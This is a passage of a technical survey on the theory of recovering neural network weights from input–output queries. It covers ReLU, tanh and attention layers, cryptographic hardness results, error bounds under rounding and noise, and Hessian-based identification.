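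Rolnick and Körding estimate, but do not prove, that the number of queries for the first layer grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the total number of neurons and the logarithm of the first layer's width. A long random line has a constant chance of crossing each hyperplane, so the number of lines needed to cross all of them grows only with the logarithm of the width. The number of kinks on each line is proportional to the total number of neurons, and fitting a hyperplane to a kink takes a number of queries proportional to the number of inputs. For later layers, the number of queries depends on how the kinks are arranged.

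### Where the method breaks

The proof that the method works assumes that the network's linear function changes whenever a neuron switches, and that the kinks of any two connected neurons cross. Even then, the theorem excludes a set of networks of measure zero. Stock and Gribonval point out that Rolnick and Körding do not describe this set explicitly, so an outsider has no complete list of conditions to check.

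Two connected neurons may have kinks that never cross. If the later neuron is off whenever the earlier one is on, a small change in the weight between them doesn't change the output, so no query can reveal the weight. If the later neuron is on whenever the earlier one is on, the complete function may still determine the weight, but the method can't find it. In both cases, the method still recovers the weights for the crossings it finds.

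A later neuron's kink can also form a closed surface around a bounded part of the input space. Random lines may miss this surface. If the kink is in several separate pieces, the learner may not be able to follow it from one piece to another and has to recognise that they belong to the same neuron.

Other difficulties come from the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position of an image, but the method treats each position as a separate neuron and so requires a great deal of computation. The method does not apply to pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values, for instance by taking the largest, and add kinks of their own.

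The learner also has to decide when to stop looking for new neurons. In Rolnick and Körding's experiments, the search for the first layer ends once a given number of neurons have been found. A learner that doesn't know the layer's width can keep searching along new lines, but can't be sure it has found every neuron. Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of small networks with several hidden layers, and most of the second layer of networks with two hidden layers.

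### Guarantees for shallow networks

Stronger assumptions make it possible to prove an upper bound on the number of queries. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) proves such bounds for networks with one or two hidden layers. For one hidden layer, the algorithm searches along a single coordinate axis. The kinks on this axis must be at least some distance η apart and lie between −1/η and 1/η, and some similar conditions must also hold.

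The most important condition is that no two straight pieces on the axis belong to the same linear function. This excludes the hat, which is zero on both sides. Under this condition, if the slope and height at two points fit the same linear function, the learner can be certain that there is no kink between them and discard that stretch, so every halving makes progress.

Once the learner has found a kink, d + 1 queries on each side determine the two linear functions that meet there. Their difference gives the neuron's weights and bias up to scaling and sign. The output weight is positive if the slope increases across the kink and negative if it decreases. These queries don't show on which side of the kink the neuron is active. Some earlier methods tried every combination of sides, which means 1,024 combinations for ten neurons and more than 10^30 for a hundred.

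Daniely and Granot avoid this by choosing the sides arbitrarily. A wrong choice changes the function only by a linear term. The learner subtracts the reconstructed neurons from the target, which leaves a linear function plus a constant, and another d + 1 queries determine both. This recovers the function exactly but not necessarily the original weights, because some neurons may be reversed and representing the linear term may require extra neurons.

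The number of queries is proportional to m·(d + log(1/η)). With five inputs, ten neurons and η equal to one millionth, finding each kink takes at most 42 halvings, with two queries per halving. The total is about 1,100 queries, including those for the hyperplanes, the output signs and a last search that finds no more kinks. This is about the size of Xia and Xu's tailored dataset, even though this learner starts without knowing where the kinks are.

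The set of networks that violate the conditions for every η has measure zero. Daniely and Granot also prove that adding a random number between −2^−d and 2^−d to every weight, where d is the number of inputs, almost always gives a network that the learner can recover in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. With 100 inputs, these changes are smaller than 10^−30. So even a network that can't be recovered efficiently is very close to others that can be, though only by a learner that can detect extremely small differences in the outputs.

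For two hidden layers, they add two conditions. The first layer may not have more neurons than there are inputs, and a change in any first-layer neuron's output must always affect the final output. The second condition holds for most networks if the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. The learner then proceeds as follows:

- It collects the kinks along one axis and fits a hyperplane to each. To find out which belong to the first layer, it checks whether each hyperplane is still a kink on the far side of all the others.
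- It moves away from each first-layer kink in a direction that changes the input of that neuron alone. The output changes only on the side where the neuron is on.
- It now knows the first layer and can find an input that produces any non-negative list of first-layer outputs. This lets it query the second layer directly, as if it were a network with one hidden layer.

The total number of queries is polynomial in the widths and in log(1/η).

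Chen, Klivans and Meka give an algorithm that works for every ReLU network with one hidden layer. It needs no such conditions because it has a weaker goal, a small average squared error when the inputs follow a normal distribution. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of inputs and neurons, in limits on the weights and biases, and in the inverse of the permitted error.

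The learner divides a random line into short intervals of equal length and measures the gradient at the midpoint of each. If one neuron switches between two midpoints, the difference between the gradients gives its weights. If several similar neurons switch close together, the learner can't separate them, but Chen and colleagues prove that a much smaller group of neurons can replace them with little error. The learner then finds the output weights by linear regression. The algorithm may still miss a very narrow hat, and the next section discusses this tradeoff between exactness and efficiency.

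### When computing time is the obstacle

A learner who has received 100,000 zeros from a narrow hat function doesn't have enough information to identify it. Many functions still fit the data, and a faster computer can't determine which one is right. For deeper networks, computing time is also an obstacle, because finding the function may take too long even when the data determine it almost completely.

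*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves this using networks that compute pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn a string of bits into a single bit. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the function's value at a new input noticeably better than by guessing, even after querying it at any other inputs it chooses. Cryptographers construct such functions from problems they believe are hard, and ReLU networks of a fixed depth can compute some of these functions.

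A ReLU network also accepts real numbers that aren't bits, and its outputs on them might leak information about the key. To prevent this, the network first rounds each input number to 0 or 1 according to its sign. Because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, inputs near zero are rounded to values between 0 and 1. Another part of the network detects these inputs and subtracts a penalty large enough that the final ReLU outputs zero. The learner could therefore calculate the network's output at any input from the pseudorandom function's value at the rounded bits, so querying real numbers gives no advantage over querying bits.

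Therefore, no polynomial-time learner can recover all such networks, even approximately. A learner that reached a mean squared error of 1/16 on normally distributed inputs could also predict the pseudorandom function. Six hidden layers are enough for this result under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard cryptographic assumption about powers in certain finite groups. The result also holds at some fixed depth under another standard assumption, learning with errors.

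A rough calculation shows that queries can supply enough information even when searching for the key would take too long. Suppose the learner knows everything about the construction except a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 · 10^38 possible values. A key that gives wrong predictions for more than 1 percent of inputs has at most a 10^−41 chance of matching the answers to 9,400 random queries. The chance that any such key fits all the answers is therefore below 1 percent, so every key that does fit is almost certainly right about at least 99 percent of inputs. But trying all the keys at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

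This is consistent with the query algorithms for shallower networks. Chen, Klivans and Meka's algorithm covers one hidden layer, and Daniely and Granot's covers many networks with two. In 2022, it was still unknown at what depth, between one and six hidden layers, it becomes impossible to learn every network efficiently. A complete answer seems to require knowing how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function, which is itself a longstanding problem.

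Querying does seem to help. Chen and colleagues prove a similar hardness result, under a related cryptographic assumption, for networks with just two hidden layers when the learner receives only random examples. All these hardness results concern networks built to be difficult, so they do not show that ordinarily trained networks are hard to recover.

### Recovering an attention head

Attention layers are easier to recover than ReLU layers because the learner does not have to search for anything. The input is a sequence of tokens x_1, …, x_N, each a list of d numbers. In the simplest case, a single attention head computes a weighted average of the numbers x_i·v, where v is a fixed vector. The weight of token i is proportional to exp(x_i·W x_N), where x_N is the last token and W is a d × d matrix. The unknowns are the d entries of v and the d² entries of W.

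Bhattamishra and colleagues recover all the parameters with d² + d queries. They start with sequences of a single token x, which gets all the attention weight. The output is therefore x·v, and d queries give v.

They then use sequences of two tokens. Let e_j be the token with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and let the two tokens be e_j + u and e_j, for some vector u. The weight of the first token is α = σ(u·W e_j), where σ is the logistic sigmoid, and the output is

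v_j + α(u·v).

The learner already knows v, so it can solve for α as long as u·v is not zero. Inverting the sigmoid then gives u·W e_j, which is a linear equation for column j of W. With d different choices of u, the learner has d equations for the d entries in the column.

For example, let d = 2 and v = (2, 1). With u = e_1 and j = 2, suppose the output is 2.5. Then 1 + 2α = 2.5, so α = 0.75. The inverse sigmoid of 0.75 is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, so the entry of W in row 1 and column 2 is about 1.10.

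The number of queries equals the number of unknowns. The learner barely needs to adapt its queries to earlier answers, because it needs v only to avoid vectors u with u·v = 0. If it chose every u at random beforehand, it would avoid them with probability one. The method fails only if v is zero, in which case the output is always zero and no method can find W.

In many models, W is the product of two smaller matrices and has a rank r much smaller than d. Bhattamishra and colleagues mention r = 128 and d = 4,096 as typical sizes. For a head of this size, the general method would need about 16.8 million queries. The low-rank case needs only a constant multiple of r·d queries, where r·d is about 524,000.

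In the faster method, the learner draws two random vectors a and b and queries the sequence with tokens a + b and b. As before, the output gives the number a·W b. After enough such measurements, the learner finds the matrix of smallest nuclear norm that fits them all. The nuclear norm is a measure of size that favours matrices of low rank. A theorem from compressed sensing guarantees that this matrix is W with high probability, and finding it takes polynomial time.

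Some services return only a yes or no, such as whether the output is positive. The learner then can't calculate α from one answer and needs adaptive queries. It rescales the two tokens, using binary search to find the scale at which the answer changes. Under stronger conditions on v, this approximates each entry of W.

### Querying X and −X

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the output of attention passes through a feed-forward network, which may use ReLU. Bhattamishra and colleagues show how to remove the feed-forward network's effect when it has one hidden layer and no biases. The learner queries a sequence X, then −X, which is X with every number negated, and subtracts the second output from the first.

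Negating every token leaves the attention weights the same, because each attention score x_i·W x_N contains two tokens and their minus signs cancel. The weighted average of the tokens changes sign, and so does the input t of every ReLU neuron. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, subtracting the output for the negated tokens from the original output gives what the transformer would compute without ReLU.

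Suppose two neurons receive 3 and −2 for input X and have output weights 1 and 4. The output for X is 1·3 + 4·0 = 3, and the output for −X is 1·0 + 4·2 = 8. The difference is −5, which equals 1·3 + 4·(−2). So two queries to the transformer act as one query to an attention head without ReLU, and the learner can recover W as before.

The learner recovers the feed-forward part using sequences of one token. Attention has no effect on these sequences, so the transformer behaves like an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer. Bhattamishra and colleagues assume that the learner has an algorithm for recovering such a network. Daniely and Granot's algorithm does not apply directly to networks without biases, but Bhattamishra and colleagues conjecture that a modified version would work.

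The trick works only if the neurons have no biases. If a neuron has bias 1 and receives t = 3, then ReLU(3 + 1) − ReLU(−3 + 1) = 4, not 3. The learner must also be able to submit arbitrary vectors as tokens, since −X generally doesn't correspond to any text.

### Several heads at once

Attention layers normally have several heads, each with its own W and v, and the learner sees only the sum of their outputs. If two heads have the same W, the function depends only on the sum of their vectors v, so no query can determine the individual vectors. Bhattamishra and colleagues give this as a reason why the parameters of several heads are not identifiable in general.

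*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* removes this ambiguity by merging heads with the same W and discarding any merged head whose v is zero. The remaining heads are unique up to reordering. Sequences of three tokens are enough to distinguish any two different sets of these heads, but to recover the heads efficiently, the learner uses longer sequences, each with the token q + u followed by k copies of q.

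Consider one head, and let r = exp(u·W q) and c = u·v. The first token's weight is r/(k + r), so the output exceeds the output for q alone by cr/(k + r). With H heads, the learner therefore observes the sum

R(k) = Σ c_h r_h/(k + r_h), over h = 1, …, H.

Each head's contribution changes differently with k, so the heads can be separated. For a single head, two values of k are enough. If R(1) = 1.5 and R(2) = 1.2, then (2 + r)/(1 + r) = 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, which gives r = 3 and c = 2. This is the head from the earlier example, where u·W q was ln 3.

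For H heads, the learner needs 2H values of k. The sum R(k) is a fraction P(k)/Q(k), where the polynomial Q has degree H and P has a lower degree. If another such fraction P′/Q′ were equal to it at the same 2H values of k, the polynomial P·Q′ − P′·Q would have 2H zeros but a degree of at most 2H − 1. It would have to be zero everywhere, so the two fractions would be the same. The learner can therefore calculate P and Q. The zeros of Q are the numbers −r_h, and together with P they give every c_h.

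This produces a list of values for one choice of u and q, but doesn't show which value belongs to which head. The learner matches the lists by querying sums of vectors. Suppose the two heads have scores 1 and 4, in some order, in direction u_1, and 2 and 7 in direction u_2. If the scores for u_1 + u_2 are 3 and 11, then 1 belongs with 2 and 4 belongs with 7. If they are 6 and 8, then 1 belongs with 7 and 4 with 2. When the directions are random, only the correct matching fits, with probability one.

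The whole procedure takes exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. For eight heads and d = 64, this is 131,057 queries for 33,280 unknowns. The learner can choose all of them before seeing any output. For any given model, randomly chosen vectors work with probability one. But the calculations assume exact outputs, and the method is very sensitive to rounding, as the next section describes.

A learner who can see inside the model needs fewer inputs. Sarangi and colleagues prove that if the learner sees the output of every attention layer, d(2H + 1) + 1 suitably chosen sequences identify the function of almost every stack of attention layers with at most H heads each. For d = 64 and eight heads, that is 1,089 sequences. But this learner gets a full matrix of numbers for every layer from each sequence, while the learner who sees only the final output gets one number per query.

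*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* also covers models that combine several heads with a feed-forward ReLU network without biases. Querying both X and −X doubles the number of queries needed to recover the attention heads, to 262,114 in the example. The learner then recovers the feed-forward part without a separate algorithm. It first uses one-token sequences to find the directions in which the ReLU neurons switch, then uses longer sequences to find how much each head contributes to each neuron.

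This second stage requires that no two neurons switch between on and off at the same hyperplane for one-token sequences, and that each on/off combination of neurons gives a different slope. The learner must also know the number of heads and neurons. It then obtains a transformer that matches the original's output on every input, though it may need a little more than twice as many ReLU neurons. The theorem guarantees that the procedure ends after finitely many queries but gives no upper limit on their number.

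## Noise, rounding and approximate recovery

Most of the recovery methods so far rely on exact outputs. But computers round numbers, and a service may add noise or return only a few digits. The learner then has to settle for a network that computes nearly the same function as the target. Whether this is feasible depends on what "nearly" means and how much the reconstruction amplifies small errors in the outputs.

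### Largest error and average error

Suppose the target is a hat function on the interval from 0 to 1, with height 1 and a half-width of one millionth, and the learner guesses the zero function. The guess is wrong by 1 at the hat's peak, but its root-mean-square error over the interval is only about 0.0008. A guess can therefore be nearly perfect on average while failing completely when judged by its largest error.

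The root-mean-square error and the worst-case error are both cases of the L^p error, which raises the absolute difference between two functions to the power p, averages it over the inputs and takes the p-th root. Setting p = 2 gives the root-mean-square error. As p grows, large differences count for more, and for p = ∞ only the largest one counts, which gives the worst-case error.

A small average error is enough for someone who wants a copy that works on ordinary inputs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, list uses that need accuracy at every input, such as solving differential equations, checking faces for access control, and any task where the inputs in use differ from those in training. They also trained a network on 1,000 samples of log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x). Its average absolute error was 0.0028, but its largest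 error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as much.

### Bumps that the samples miss

For ReLU networks with unlimited weights, the worst-case error has no upper limit, because the function can have a bump of any height between two samples. Berner and colleagues therefore limit the size of the weights. This also limits how steep the function can be, so a narrower bump has to be lower. More samples then reduce the error, but very slowly if the network has many inputs.

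Their proof uses bumps that are zero outside a small cube. A bump with d inputs is built by adding d hats of height 1, one for each input, subtracting d − 1 and applying ReLU. If any hat is zero, the hats add up to at most d − 1, so the result is zero. At the centre every hat equals 1, so the result is 1. Each hat takes three neurons, so a width of 3d is enough.

Now suppose the learner takes m samples from the unit cube, where every input number lies between 0 and 1.

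1. Divide the unit cube into at least 2m equal small cubes. At least half of them contain no sample.
2. Put a bump in one of the empty cubes. It is zero at every sample, so the learner receives the same outputs as for the zero function.
3. The learner makes the same guess for this bump and for its negative. For at least one of them, the guess is wrong by the bump's height or more.
4. The sides of the small cubes are proportional to m^(−1/d). Since the steepness is limited, the height of the bump is proportional to m^(−1/d) too.

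With 15 inputs, cutting each side of the unit cube in half gives 2^15 = 32,768 smaller cubes. So 16,384 samples leave at least half of these cubes empty, even though each cube spans half the range of every input. To halve the error bound, the learner needs 2^15 times as many samples.

As with narrow hats, choosing the samples adaptively or at random doesn't help, because every answer is zero until a sample hits the bump, and any list of samples misses at least half of the possible bumps.

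For the L^p error, the lower bound is proportional to m^(−1/p − 1/d). The factor m^(−1/p) appears because the bump occupies only about 1/m of the volume. For the worst-case error, p = ∞ and this factor equals 1.

Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound. The learner can sample on a regular grid and give every other input the output of a nearby sample. The error is then at most the maximum steepness times the distance to that sample, and this bound is again proportional to m^(−1/d). No strategy therefore achieves a better exponent than a fixed grid for the worst-case error over all these networks.

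### How large the numbers are

In their numerical example, Berner and colleagues ask for a worst-case error of 1/1024 on every ReLU network with L layers, including the output layer, widths up to 3d and no weight larger than c. This takes at least

2^d · c^(dL) · (3d)^(d(L−2))

samples. For d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, this is about 10^160, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, for which 10^80 is a common estimate. A network of this size has only 11,116 parameters.

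The number is so large partly because the class contains very steep functions. If every weight and bias is 2, the output can reach about 1.7 · 10^13, so an error of 1/1024 is a very strict requirement. Even a much looser requirement would be out of reach with 10^15 samples, because the same bound implies that the error for some network would still be at least 4.6 million.

A stricter limit on the weights makes much more difference. If the squares of the weights in each layer add up to at most 4, the lower bound falls from 10^160 to about 7 · 10^15 samples. If they add up to at most 1, it falls below one sample, so it sets no meaningful limit at this accuracy. The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but only at much finer accuracies. The upper bound is also far above the lower one. When the squares add up to at most 4, it guarantees success only with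 about 4 · 10^85 samples. Berner and colleagues conjecture that neither bound is the best possible.

Unlike the hardness results based on pseudorandom functions, this result needs no cryptographic assumption. It holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time, because the samples don't contain the information it needs. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) describes a related problem for functions that networks can only approximate. The error of the best network with n parameters may shrink as quickly as n^(−α) for a large α, but the error that a learner can guarantee from n samples may shrink much more slowly.

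### Why the average error is easier

For a fixed average error, Sarangi and colleagues need a number of random samples proportional to L·P·ln P. In the example with 11,116 parameters (P) and seven layers (L), this product is about 725,000. The number of samples needed is the product times a constant that depends on the accuracy and the desired probability of success.

If a network disagrees with the target on more than 1 percent of inputs, the probability that it matches the target on N random inputs is less than 0.99^N. If there are K such networks, the probability that any of them matches is less than K · 0.99^N. Few samples are enough to make that probability small because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of K. Even for K = 10^1000, about 231,000 samples bring it below 1 percent.

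A ReLU architecture has infinitely many rivals to the target, but a finite list of inputs allows only finitely many patterns of disagreement with it. Sarangi and colleagues record the inputs on which each rival disagrees with the target. On a list of M inputs, the number of different records grows no faster than a fixed power of M. This is because the output at each input is a polynomial in the weights as long as no neuron switches on or off, and a given number of polynomials can have only a limited number of sign combinations.

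The proof then adds a second random sample of the same size, which the learner never needs to draw. A rival that disagrees with the target on more than 1 percent of inputs but fits the first sample would probably disagree with it at many points of the second. Because both samples come from the same distribution, the disagreements are very unlikely to all fall in the second. The probability of such a split falls exponentially with the sample size, while the number of records grows only polynomially, so the probability that any such rival fits the first sample soon becomes tiny.

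The proof directly shows that, with high probability, every network that fits the samples has exactly the target's output on all but a small share of inputs. In terms of Carlini and colleagues' two tolerances, ε is zero and p is positive. The limit on the average error follows because bounded weights and inputs give bounded outputs, so even complete failure on that small share of inputs adds only a limited amount to the average.

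That limited amount can still be large. If the outputs can reach 10^13, the share of inputs with errors must be extremely small for the mean squared error to be small, and the constant in front of L·P·ln P grows accordingly. If the learner is also given the outputs of the hidden neurons, the factor L disappears.

The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that the samples came from. A copy learned from photographs may match the original network on nearly all photographs and be wrong on every X-ray image. The result does not give a way to find a network that fits the samples, either.

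### Rounding gives tanh networks bumps too

A tanh network can't be exactly zero in one region and non-zero in another. With exact outputs, a bump therefore changes the output almost everywhere, if only by a tiny amount, but rounding can erase these tiny changes. Grohs and Trödler use this in *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (June 2026) to extend the argument about bumps from ReLU to tanh networks. They assume only that the computer rounds every output below some threshold to zero.

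Their networks first form a wide, shallow bump and then sharpen it:

- The first layer has two tanh neurons for each input number. The difference tanh(ay + b) − tanh(ay − b), where y is the distance from the centre in that direction, is largest at y = 0 and falls off on both sides.
- The second layer averages these differences and subtracts a threshold. The result is slightly positive near the centre and negative outside a small cube.
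- Each of the following layers applies a function of the form tanh(ax) with a > 1, which pushes positive values up towards a fixed point x* and negative ones down towards −x*.
- The output layer adds a constant that cancels the lower value. This leaves a value very close to zero outside the cube and a clearly positive value near the centre.

For a = 2, the fixed point x* is about 0.96. If the second layer gives 0.05 at one input and −0.13 at another, six rounds of tanh(2x) turn these values into 0.94 and −0.96. Each further round divides the lower value's distance from −x* by about six.

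Wide layers do this much faster. If a layer has 45 identical neurons and every outgoing weight is 2, each neuron in the next layer computes tanh(90x). Near the fixed point, one such layer reduces the remaining distance by a factor of about 10^75. A few layers therefore push the value below the threshold outside the cube, and the remaining layers can make the bump narrower.

The rest of the argument is the same as for ReLU. With enough possible positions for the bump, any list of samples misses at least half of them, and if the bump is in a missed position, the learner receives only zeros after rounding. For networks with 15 inputs, 12 layers of width 45, weights of at most 2 and a threshold of 10^−69, Grohs and Trödler prove that even 10^71 samples leave a worst-case error of at least 0.49. Some pairs of these networks differ by at most 2 · 10^−69 at every sample but by about 0.5 somewhere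 else.

More samples reduce the error less for tanh networks than for ReLU networks. A ReLU bump has to become lower as it becomes narrower, but repeated tanh layers keep the bump at full height. The lower bound on the worst-case error therefore stays constant up to a limit on the number of samples, beyond which the theorem no longer applies. This limit can grow exponentially with the depth. For the L^p error, the bound up to the limit is proportional to m^(−1/p), where m is the number of samples, so for p = 2 a hundred times as many samples reduce the bound by a factor of ten.

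The threshold in the example is much finer than the precision of most computations. Standard 64-bit arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, but it can also store numbers as small as about 5 · 10^−324, so 10^−100 does not round to zero. Grohs and Trödler show that, with suitable parameters, their theorem still holds for a threshold of 10^−306 and 10^13 samples. They also suggest adding a constant to the output so that it is close to 1 outside the bump. Differences much smaller than 10^−16 then disappear in rounding, and recovery fails even with many more samples.

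### A limit on how much errors grow

In November 2026, Grohs and Trödler proved a result that at first seems to contradict their earlier one. It strengthens the theorem that almost every list of 2P + 1 inputs identifies a tanh network. Choose a bounded region of inputs and a compact set of regular weight settings, which means that the set is bounded and includes its limit points. Then for almost every list of 2P + 1 inputs there is a number δ > 0, the stability constant, such that any two networks in the set satisfy

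largest difference at the samples ≥ δ · largest difference in the region.

This limits the effect of noise. Suppose each observed output is wrong by at most ε, and the learner finds weights in the set that match the observations to within η. By the triangle inequality, the learner's network and the target differ by at most ε + η at the samples, and so by at most (ε + η)/δ anywhere in the region. If ε and η are both 10^−10 and δ is 10^−4, the error is at most 2 · 10^−6.

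The inequality also helps when no network computes the target exactly. If the learner picks the network in the set that best fits the 2P + 1 samples, its worst-case error is at most 1 + 2/δ times the smallest error of any network in the set. For δ = 0.1, the factor is 21.

In general, no such constant exists for ReLU networks. If two networks compute different hat functions that are nonzero only between the samples, the left side of the inequality is zero while the right side is positive.

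For tanh networks, the proof treats pairs of networks with nearby weights separately from pairs with distant weights. Near a regular setting of the weights, every small weight change affects the function. By the finite witness theorem, it also affects the outputs at almost any 2P + 1 samples. We can therefore choose P of these outputs whose derivatives with respect to the weights form an invertible matrix. Let s be the matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how strongly the P outputs respond to the weight change that affects them least. A small weight change of length t then changes the P outputs by at least about s·t in total and the function by at most Λ·t, where Λ measures how sensitive the function is to its weights.

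If the weights are far apart even after reordering and sign changes, the two functions are different, so the outputs differ at some sample. Because the set is compact, these differences can't come arbitrarily close to zero, and they have a smallest positive value a. Combining both cases gives

δ ≥ (1/Λ) · min(s/(2√P), a/D),

where D is the diameter of the set of weights. The proof establishes that s and a are positive but puts no number on either of them.

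The two steep tanh neurons from earlier, tanh(1000(x − 0.245)) and tanh(1000(x − 0.255)), show how small δ can be. They differ by at most 1.6 · 10^−39 at the samples 0, 0.1, …, 1, but by almost 2 at x = 0.25, between two samples. For these samples and any set of weights that contains both networks, δ is therefore at most about 8 · 10^−40. If the outputs have rounding errors of 10^−16, the guarantee allows an error of about 10^23, which is useless for functions whose values stay between −1 and 1.

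A small s also slows the search for the weights. Grohs and Trödler study projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error on the samples fastest, then returns them to the permitted range if they have left it. With exact outputs and a starting point close enough to the target, each step reduces the distance to the correct weights by at least a fixed factor. Let s now be the smallest singular value of the derivative matrix for all the samples, and M the largest. The theorem guarantees a tenfold reduction in this distance in about 4.6 · (M/s)² steps at the largest step size it covers. If M is 1,000 times s, that is 4.6 million steps. The theorem also requires a closer starting point as s gets smaller.

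Their other method, projected Gauss–Newton, solves a linear approximation of the problem at every step and converges faster as it approaches the target. But it needs a starting point close to the target, which an outsider generally does not have.

### Why the two tanh results are compatible

A tanh network with the dimensions in the June example has 21,466 parameters. Almost every list of 42,933 inputs therefore identifies its function if the outputs are exact, but even 10^71 inputs are not enough if the computer rounds values below 10^−69 to zero. The stability constant δ explains both results. If two networks differ by at most 2 · 10^−69 at the samples and by about 0.5 elsewhere, δ can't be larger than about 4 · 10^−69 for any set of networks that contains both. So δ is positive, as the November theorem requires, but far too small to be useful.

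That theorem does not cover the networks in the June proof, because their second layer consists of identical neurons and regular networks have no identical neurons within a layer. But there are regular settings arbitrarily close to every irregular one, so we can make all the neurons slightly different while changing the outputs as little as we like. The resulting networks are regular, and a compact set that contains them has a stability constant of about the same tiny size.

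The learner therefore needs more digits, and extra samples make up for missing digits only if there are astronomically many of them. To guarantee an error below 0.01 with δ = 4 · 10^−69, the outputs must be accurate to about 4 · 10^−71. Extraction in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can work only where errors grow far less than this.

For ReLU networks, extra digits would not solve the problem, since a bump that no sample hits leaves no trace in any digit.

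### Recovering weights from curvature

Other work avoids the worst cases by making assumptions about the target. The main idea is to recover the weights from the target's derivatives. The gradient of a single neuron g(a·x) is a multiple of a, so the learner can read off the direction of a. With several neurons, the gradient is a mixture of their weight vectors, and the learner needs second derivatives to separate them.

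For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ g_k(a_k·x), the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

Σ g_k″(a_k·x) · a_k a_kᵀ.

Here a_k a_kᵀ is the rank-one matrix whose (i, j) entry is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of a_k. The Hessian at every input is therefore a linear combination of the same few rank-one matrices, with coefficients that vary from input to input.

For example, let a_1 = (1, 0) and a_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The two rank-one matrices have the rows

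A_1: (1, 0), (0, 0) and A_2: (0.36, 0.48), (0.48, 0.64).

Suppose the Hessians at two inputs are H_1 = A_1 + A_2 and H_2 = 2A_1 + A_2. The learner sees only H_1 and H_2, but can search their linear combinations for matrices of rank one. Apart from their multiples, the only ones are H_2 − H_1 = A_1 and 2H_1 − H_2 = A_2. These give both weight vectors, up to length and sign.

Fornasier, Klock and Rauchensteiner (2019), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended this idea to a second hidden layer. The Hessian then also contains matrices made from what they call entangled weights. These are the weight vectors of the second layer after multiplication by the first layer's weights and by the slopes of its activations. The slopes depend on the input, so the learner takes all its samples close to a single point, where they hardly change. The recovery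 proceeds in three steps:

1. The learner estimates Hessians at many nearby points from differences between outputs.
2. It finds the space of matrices that best fits all these Hessians. Small errors in individual Hessians have only a limited effect on this space.
3. Within the space, it looks for matrices of rank one by maximizing the largest singular value among matrices whose squared entries add up to 1. The maximum possible value is 1, and only matrices of rank one reach it.

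The number of samples is polynomial in the size of the network, and the method tolerates small perturbations. *Stable Recovery of Entangled Weights* (Fiedler, Fornasier and colleagues, 2021) extended it to deeper pyramidal networks, whose layers get narrower towards the output. For D inputs and m neurons, the extended method needs a number of samples proportional to D²·m, and the learner can choose all of them beforehand. For 50 inputs and 100 neurons, D²·m is 250,000.

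The guarantee covers only the entangled weights, so the learner still has to work out which layer each vector belongs to and find the remaining scaling factors and biases. For two hidden layers with sigmoid-like activations, Fornasier and colleagues use a rule of thumb to assign the layers. They move far out in the direction of each recovered vector, and if the gradient shrinks toward zero, they assign the vector to the second layer, and otherwise to the first. They then fit the remaining parameters by least squares. This works in their experiments, but they have no proof that it always does.

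Noise affects second derivatives more than the outputs themselves. To estimate a second derivative, the learner compares outputs at points a small distance h apart and divides by h². Rounding errors of 10^−16 become errors of about 10^−16/h². A larger h reduces these errors but increases the approximation error, which is proportional to h² for the usual symmetric formula. The best compromise is h of about 10^−4, which leaves an error of roughly 10^−8, so the learner loses about half of the 16 digits. The error therefore grows by a factor of about 10^8, far less than the factor of 10^68 in the worst case.

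The method can't find narrow tanh bumps, and its assumptions exclude them. It requires weight vectors that point in clearly different directions and Hessians that vary enough to identify all of those vectors. A network with a narrow bump has identical or nearly identical neurons, and away from the bump its second derivatives are too small to measure. The method doesn't work for ReLU networks either, because they are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

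### Do ordinary networks contain such bumps?

The lower bounds show that some networks in each class are hard to recover, but not that these networks are common. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the difficulty is typical. If the architecture has enough spare neurons to build a bump, a learner with too few samples can't rule one out, even if the target has none.

Some experiments do find narrow features that the samples miss. Berner and colleagues trained networks to imitate 40 ReLU networks with random weights, each with one or three inputs, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. They varied the width of the imitating network, the random seed and the batch size across 8,640 training runs. The worst-case errors stayed clearly above the average errors. With one input, the worst-case error seemed to level off as the number of samples increased. The largest errors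 occurred at spikes in the target that lay between the samples, much like the bumps in their proof.

These spikes were small, however. In the detailed example, which used 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027, about seven times the root mean square error of 0.0004. The theoretical bumps are far more extreme, and building them requires large weights that combine precisely in layer after layer, which rarely happens with random weights.

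A large error after training also doesn't prove that the samples lack the information needed to recover the network, since the training method may be the cause. Fiedler and colleagues report that ordinary training on their smooth networks with generic weights reached a low average error, but the worst-case error stopped improving at a fairly high level. Their method, which uses the Hessians, recovered networks of this kind and approximated them well at every input. Well-chosen samples therefore did contain the information for these targets, but ordinary training didn't use it.

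Berner and colleagues also point to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a trained network's answer. These show that trained networks can be very steep in places. But if the network gives different answers on the two sides of a steep boundary, a learner can locate the boundary quickly by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Adversarial examples do not show that trained networks contain bumps, which have the same function value on all sides.

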